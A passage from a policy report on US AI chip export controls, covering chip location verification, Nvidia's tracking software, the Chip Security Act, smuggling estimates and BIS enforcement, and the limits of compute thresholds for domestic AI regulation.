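Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer. The signature prevents another computer near the server from answering in the chip's place, as long as the key stays secret. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

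maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

A round trip of 5 milliseconds is 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 500 kilometers of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend, and routers and the chip itself take time to handle the message. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometers to the maximum distance, so delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

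A fast reply therefore proves more than a slow one. Take a landmark server in Singapore, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Hong Kong:

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes, but it could also be next door on a slow connection |

Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and suggests satellite links as a complement to or substitute for the internet. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports tracking, puts median accuracy at about 60 miles and considers that enough to identify the country almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for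 Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a best case of about 20 miles, which it traces to a Georgetown University research center. Even 20 miles is too coarse to tell some Malaysian data centers from ones in Singapore, but it is easily enough to show that a chip in either country is not in China.

The test doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand that could have passed it every day. The test also works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, but Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A register that recorded when each chip was due to start running would let BIS ask about any that had never responded to the test.

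A thief who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer from another location, and anyone who controlled a landmark server could falsify the timing. The servers therefore have to be secure as well as close to the chip, and the owner has to keep the chip connected. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a capable adversary could also distort the delays. They recommend more servers near high-risk countries and a register that links each chip to a site.

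### Nvidia's tracking software

The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of security experts has demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The team used Google's cloud servers, so a full network might not need much new equipment.

Estimates of how long a real system would take vary widely. According to Transformer, IAPS thought six months might be enough, while critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the method highly feasible in 2025 but estimated that it would take two to four years, partly because of security concerns. The paper says H100s seem to have a feature that stops owners from reinstalling older firmware, but expresses doubt that it is secure enough, in which case new chips could be necessary.

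Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source, read-only program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the strongest check is missing for the chips that BIS has licensed for China. The H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware could support more than the product offers.

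On November 30, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, so that they could prove their chips' locations in BIS audits. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, they would equal only about 340,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's early 2026 estimate.

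Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked Nvidia's figure, and that the company hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer who refuses. It is also unclear whether BIS will get any data outside an audit. For now, the government would rely on a chip seller to report problems with its own customers. The requirement is still a real change because it makes tracking a condition of business for companies that had been free to ignore it.

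### Chips that limit their own use

Location checks only report. More intrusive designs would let someone other than the owner decide what a chip may do.

With a **renewable operating license**, a chip would run only while it held a signed permission, valid for a set time or amount of computing. The chipmaker or a regulator would renew the permission for owners who followed the rules. A smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out, even if nobody found it. But the same feature would let Washington shut down an honest customer's chips in a trade dispute, and a thief who stole the issuer's signing key could keep smuggled chips running. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches" and that nobody should require them. Since an expiring license can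 also disable a chip, Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, is unlikely to build one voluntarily.

**Limits on linking chips** would let each chip form fast connections with only a few others, as Heim and colleagues have proposed. Each chip could store a list of approved chips and block fast links to any others. A front company that bought chips in many small orders could not easily join them into a training cluster. The limit would have to be strict, because the slower links on Nvidia's A800 did little to hinder training.

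**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees**, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious design. A secure, tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip would check what the chip does against rules that could change. In principle, it could confirm how much computing went into a training run without revealing the model, which no location check can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to a FlexHEG would probably take less than a year. It also argues that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because officials could trust the chip wherever it was. Both judgments depend on having a working secure processor, and the main difficulty is building one that a government can't break when it has physical possession of the chip.

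### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced it in the House. It covered the advanced chips and computers that BIS already controls, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification in all of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the text to the annual defense bill.

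The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is much more flexible than the original. Every covered chip that someone exports, or transfers within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether it has gone to a prohibited destination. Commerce could accept several kinds:

- audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- attestations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips
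- location verification by timed messages

Commerce could set different requirements for different countries and companies. For example, it might accept a signed statement from Microsoft for a data center in Japan but require timed messages for a reseller in Malaysia.

| Time after enactment | What Commerce does |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Proposes regulations |
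| 1 year | Issues the final rule |
| 2 years | Reports on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| About 4 years | Latest date for requiring stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

If the defense bill becomes law in December 2026, the first requirement is due by December 2027. Rehman considers that far too slow given how fast AI is advancing, and wants the public to press Commerce to finish early. Commerce does need some of that time to work out how to apply the rule in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad. But Nvidia's software is already on sale, so a basic location check probably shouldn't take a year.

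The bill also became weaker between March and June. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm a chip's location, but under the June text Commerce "may" include that duty. A register of locations and users is also optional. Rehman would make it compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty. The register also matters for ordinary enforcement, because a chip that never responds to location checks will go unnoticed unless someone expects a response.

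Commerce could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and other conditions were met, but it would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. The bill doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so the government wouldn't learn anything from it about domestic training runs.

Eastland reports that the bill went through the defense negotiations with minimal changes, though the White House could still ask for more changes before the final text came out. Congress has passed the annual defense bill every year for half a century, so it will probably do so again.

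### Security, trust and cost

The chip industry's main technical objection, that tracking may be infeasible, is now much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports his account.

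Security is a more serious concern. Any feature that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe, and a feature that can disable a chip would be a valuable target for criminals and hostile governments. This is a strong argument against kill switches but a weaker one against location checks, which need to send only a signed number and not the customer's data. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. But the June text says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, hardware changes for location checks or anything that seriously weakens security. It also leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. Congress could reassure foreign buyers by turning that clause into a ban.

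Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 about possible security holes in the H20, the chip it was then allowed to sell in China. Transformer reports that the tracking bill seemed to have added to their concern. Nvidia denied having any backdoors and argued that such features would make customers abroad lose trust in it. Beijing has since been suspicious of the H200 too, merely because the chips pass through the United States for testing, so dropping the bill would probably not have ended its suspicion.

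Buyers in countries like Brazil and Malaysia matter more, because Washington wants to keep them as customers. They have few alternatives while Huawei's output is so small, but they may resent a foreign government being able to check on their equipment. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, which could be the basis for a bargain. A Malaysian company might well accept a location check if it meant getting chips in weeks, without a long license review.

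Chips already abroad are a bigger gap, because the bill would apply to them only when they change hands. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that Nvidia could add location checks to older chips with a firmware update. That is probably true for owners who install the update, but smugglers wouldn't. Updating every honest owner's chips would still help, because it would leave investigators with a much shorter list of chips that hadn't reported their location.

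Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that tracking makes sense only if the US government wants to limit China's access to chips. The H200s in Hong Kong illustrate his point, because a perfect tracking system would have shown hundreds of thousands of them where BIS had allowed them to go.

Cost is a poor reason to reject basic tracking. IAPS researchers put the firmware work at under $1 million. They estimate that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $25,000 per server per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure equals the price of 500 H200 chips at $25,000 each.

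Chipmakers would pay most of the cost of tracking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, mainly for the equivalent of ten more employees, but doesn't estimate what the mechanisms would cost the industry. Ten people could not audit data centers around the world, so if Commerce chose inspections over timed messages, exporters or their customers would probably have to hire the auditors. Tamper-resistant processors would need years of research before chipmakers could sell them. The bill directs Commerce to support that research where necessary but provides no money for it, and the most likely source of funding is the CHIPS Act research fund.

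## Smuggling and enforcement

Tracking can show BIS that chips are missing, but investigators still have to find out who took them and bring a case. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. BIS has collected some very large fines from companies in the chip industry, but its second-largest ever, in February 2026, was for chipmaking machines rather than AI chips.

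### How many chips have reached China

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000. The researchers took order sizes and other inputs from press reports of smuggling, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain input. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

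Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated total smuggling from the supply end and the Chinese end. For the supply end, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted that figure for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and a weighted blend gave 660,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier extended CNAS's work to 2025 and got 452,000.

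| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
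| Epoch AI, 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected:

total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share detected

If all 282,000 detected H100 equivalents reached China, the total smuggled there would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considered rates across this range, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

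The known cases are also uncertain. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000, and the allegations in both cases were unproven when Epoch AI used them. If either case turned out to be much smaller than alleged, the supply-side estimate would fall sharply.

Customs records offer a partial check on smuggling estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries don't always record origin and destination the same way, but the gap makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

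### What the cases show

The largest prosecution is the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say the three defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company and that most of the servers went on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million of them to China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China. It also notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company long before the charges became public.

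In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about an alleged attempt to smuggle at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. President Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China. The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty, and the authorities detained two other men, according to Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s from the Houston company that the plea deal indicates reached China.

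Singapore has brought a case as well. In early 2025 it arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, CNAS reports.

BIS itself can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* describes three recent settlements with large companies:

| Company | What it sold | Value of illegal sales | BIS fine | Time from last violation to fine |
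|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip design tools | $45 million | $95 million | Nearly 5 years |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | $126 million | $252 million | At least 3 years |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software | $72 million | $36 million | 21 months |

Bosch reported itself and paid a penalty of half the value of the sales involved, while Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty. Cadence also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, which brought its total payments to $140 million.

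Fines like these should worry a company with assets and a reputation, but they may not deter a smuggler. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them for $150 million to $200 million, a markup that Epoch AI considers possible. The profit is $50 million to $100 million. If one smuggler in four pays the maximum fine of $200 million, the average fine is $50 million per smuggler, which wipes out the profit only at the low end of that range. A front company may also have nothing left by the time BIS fines it, so prison and the seizure of chips probably deter this kind of smuggler more.

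### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it emerged in 2023, when a Chinese gaming and cloud company set up a unit in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly rented them to Chinese companies or sent them to China. The two accusations are very different because renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally legal at the time.

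The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed rests largely on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also be in a warehouse. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none.

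Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by BIS, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department*. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the Justice Department is criminally investigating the company but had not charged it by late November 2026. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

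The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Commerce did not put the company on the Entity List until 17 months later, on November 23, 2026.

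Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the wait. He said Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Global News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump's explanation was about diplomacy rather than the good reasons investigators sometimes have to wait, such as protecting evidence. Nvidia's decision to stop selling did not bind other suppliers, whereas a listing would have.

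Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, which Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) linked to scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed. The board reinstated him on November 23, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies, including an Alibaba unit in Singapore, whose inclusion Alibaba calls "erroneous". Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, thinks the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because Commerce left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips, and that BIS will now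 presume denial if Megaspeed applies for a license. The omission therefore matters mainly for weaker chips.

### The agency that has to do the work

When CNAS published its 2025 study, BIS had a budget of $191 million, including about $55 million for export enforcement. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made profits of more than twice that enforcement budget. Congress has since added $44 million a year for enforcement, and BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers, according to Miller & Chevalier. For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for another $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team.

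Funding has not yet made the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faster. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS processed license applications more slowly in 2025 and early 2026, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS added 143 names to the Entity List in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026. Its suspension of the rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

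Official figures allow a rough estimate of how many data centers BIS could inspect. The Congressional Budget Office's figures for the Chip Security Act put the cost of ten more BIS employees at roughly $240,000 each per year. At that rate, the extra $44 million would pay for about 180 people. If two inspectors need two weeks for each data center, including travel and paperwork, each pair could make 23 visits a year.

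The number of sites depends on their size. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100 equivalents in early 2026. If a fifth of them are outside the United States, those 3 million would fill 375 data centers of 8,000 chips each, or about 4,000 data centers of 757 chips each. BIS told sellers in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centers of about the larger size, and 757 chips is the threshold in the remote access rule.

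| Inspectors | Visits a year | Time to visit 375 large sites | Time to visit 4,000 small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 3.3 years | 35 years |
| 180 | 2,070 | 2 months | 1.9 years |

BIS could not spend its whole budget increase on data center inspections, because it also enforces controls on everything from aircraft parts to gun silencers. It also needs the host government's permission to visit a site. Even so, regular inspections of the largest foreign data centers look affordable. Small sites are harder to cover, and for those BIS would have to rely on random selection, location checks and tips.

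### Which remedies would help most

Hiring more enforcement staff should come first, because every other remedy produces leads that someone has to follow up. CNAS argues that the extra spending would pay for itself, since several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a fine of more than $200 million. That is optimistic when the violator is a shell company, but large manufacturers do pay their fines.

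**Whistleblower rewards** would bring in information that inspectors rarely get. An employee of a server maker may know that an order makes no sense, and a technician at a data center may notice that racks are missing. CNAS proposes copying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In a case the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. The SEC has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar program for export controls.

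CNAS also proposes letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. This would partly solve the problem Bessent described, because a citizen could act even if Commerce did not. Weak lawsuits could burden careful companies or interfere with a secret investigation, but Congress could reduce that risk by letting the Justice Department take over or dismiss a case.

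**Stricter duties on sellers** are easy to justify after the Megaspeed case. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In December 2026 he told two House committees that he did not deny the reports of smuggling. He could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that Huang said Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge".

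Nvidia may have followed the law and still missed diversion. Epoch AI cites one smuggler's $120 million order that was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia. The seller's own inspections are therefore not enough. CNAS wants a rule requiring companies to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership. BIS could also require sellers to explain large gaps between the processors they have shipped and those they can find. A seller that had shipped 136,000 processors and could find only 86,000 would have to report the difference and stop shipping until the customer accounted for the rest. Making sellers liable for every diversion, however careful they had been, would go too far because it would give them a reason to abandon small customers in countries such as Malaysia.

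**Sanctions on countries that tolerate diversion** are the riskiest remedy, because BIS needs the help of police and customs officers in the countries where diversion happens. BIS has already imposed a license requirement on five countries and threatened more. Malaysia now says it will tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies. Pressure may have prompted this, but the publicity around Megaspeed explains it equally well. Washington would do better to offer faster licenses to governments that inspect data centers and share the results, and to reserve sanctions for those that refuse.

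### How to tell whether enforcement is working

Estimates of smuggling should eventually fall, but they could rise first. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on known cases, so uncovering more of them would raise the estimate unless Epoch AI also raised its assumed detection rate. The estimate could also fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as Chinese companies being able to buy H200s legally. Random inspections of data centers would give a better measure. If inspectors checked 3,000 chips a year and the number missing fell from 150 to 30, diversion from those data centers would have dropped by about four-fifths.

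The number of violations found also needs careful interpretation. A working system would probably find more at first, as inspectors reached data centers that nobody had checked, and fewer later. If BIS reported no violations from the start, it might not be looking for them.

Speed is the easiest part of enforcement to judge. Nearly five years passed between Cadence's last violation and its fine, and in that time Nvidia replaced its A100 with the H100 and then with Blackwell chips. By mid-2025, Commerce knew of Nvidia's decision not to sell to Megaspeed and had the results of a site visit. It could have blacklisted Megaspeed or publicly cleared it before the end of that year.

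## Extending the regime to AI developers in the United States

Even if BIS found every missing chip abroad, it could still know nothing about training runs in the United States. Export law applies when goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or a foreign person, but most frontier training happens on chips that never leave the United States. The remote access rule covers only foreign data centers. A regime meant to reduce the danger from powerful AI would therefore miss most of the developers it should cover if it relied on these rules alone.

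### What a domestic arm would do

Suppose a developer in Texas rents 100,000 H100s for a month to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. A full domestic arm would involve five steps:

1. **Register the cluster.** The data center's owner tells the government where the chips are and how much computing power they have.
2. **Report the run.** Before training starts, the developer says how much compute it will use and how it will protect the weights.
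3. **Check the customer.** The cloud company confirms who is renting the chips and keeps records of how many they use and for how long.
4. **Meet standards.** Above a threshold, the developer has to guard the weights and test the model for dangerous abilities.
5. **Get permission.** In the strictest version, the developer needs a license to start, and officials can pause the run.

Officials could compare developers' reports with cloud companies' bills. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so the bills would reveal if a developer had reported only a tenth of what it used. A developer could split the work among several cloud companies, so someone in government would have to add up each customer's bills across companies. Google and other companies that own their chips don't get bills from an outside cloud company, so officials would need to check their power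 records or visit their sites.

Registers, reports and customer checks only produce information. Security and testing standards cost developers money, and a licensing requirement lets officials block a company's main product.

### The reporting rule that BIS drafted

The federal government has tried the reporting part. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs and clusters. BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies and individuals in the United States would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had done either of these things or planned to within six months:

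- train a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquire a cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second

BIS would then have sent questions about the developer's security, who owned the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

The six-month outlook was important because a cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, finishes a 10^26-operation training run in 29 days. If the quarterly reports had covered only past activity, BIS could have learned about a run after it was over.

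BIS drafted the cluster threshold less carefully, without specifying whether to use a chip's 16-bit or 8-bit speed. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, but only half as many at 8-bit speed. BIS could have avoided the problem by using its own measure, TPP, which adjusts for bit length. At 16-bit speed, the threshold was 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times what a foreign data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

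BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with it. That is about 333 hours each, a trivial amount of work for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information and inspect records to find out whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that the armed forces would depend on AI models and needed to know whether they were reliable and secure. That argument is a plausible reason to request information but a strained basis for a whole safety regime. A Mercatus Center paper notes that the order also grew out of concerns about discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense. The proposal stayed fairly close to the act because it asked only for information and gave BIS no power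 to require a test or stop a training run.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and BIS never finished the rule.

### What developers face now

Compute thresholds remain in state and European law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois laws also use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above that level poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

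Most of what the federal government asks of developers is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks them to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. The order selects models by their hacking ability on a classified test, not by compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of licensing and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

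On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies also do not promise to tell the government about a cluster or a training run.

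### The export order against Anthropic

Commerce has applied export law to an AI developer in the United States. On June 12, 2026, Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

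The letter gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. On June 26, Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, and the department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

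Lutnick cited one power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and another to stop diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what exactly counts as an export when the weights stay in the United States, as they did here, and a court might well ask the same question.

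Even if the order was lawful, it is a poor substitute for domestic regulation. It dealt with finished models, so it did nothing about training. Officials showed that they could get a model shut down in a day, but they never published a standard that Anthropic or its competitors could meet. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such decisions can come to function as a rule without public comment.

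### How a compute threshold wears out

A fixed threshold loses force as algorithms improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. The calculation is simple:

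compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^years

If the compute needed to train a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. The table also shows how many H100s could do the training in 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Yearly factor | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | H100s for a 30-day run |
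|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1.0 × 10^26 | 97,500 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10,800 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 975 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 27 |

Twenty-seven H100s fit in four ordinary servers and would cost about $109,000 to rent for the month, at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used. No regulator could keep track of everyone with that much money. At the slowest rate, by contrast, the compute needed would take about six years to fall a thousandfold, which leaves time to adjust. The table assumes a constant rate, and nobody knows which row is most accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

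Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, or train a small model on a stronger one's answers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, is easier to deal with because it is a form of training, so a regulator can count the compute it uses. BIS's 2024 proposal defined training broadly enough to include it, but applied the threshold to a "training run". If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and later used 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be over the threshold, but the proposal didn't say clearly whether to add the two.

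The harder problem is inference, the compute used when a model is run. Many models now give better answers when they work on a question for longer, so a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many of these techniques reach a plateau that more compute cannot raise. Barnett adds that if a dangerous level of performance takes a lot of inference, only large clusters can provide it. That is a good reason to register clusters by size, regardless of their use.

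### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but it would have to guess the rate. If it divided the threshold by 3 each year when the right factor was 10, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. Each cut would also bring in smaller companies, which would have to spend 333 hours on paperwork, or two months of an employee's time.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. So many models are now trained this way that the lower threshold would probably become the only one that mattered.

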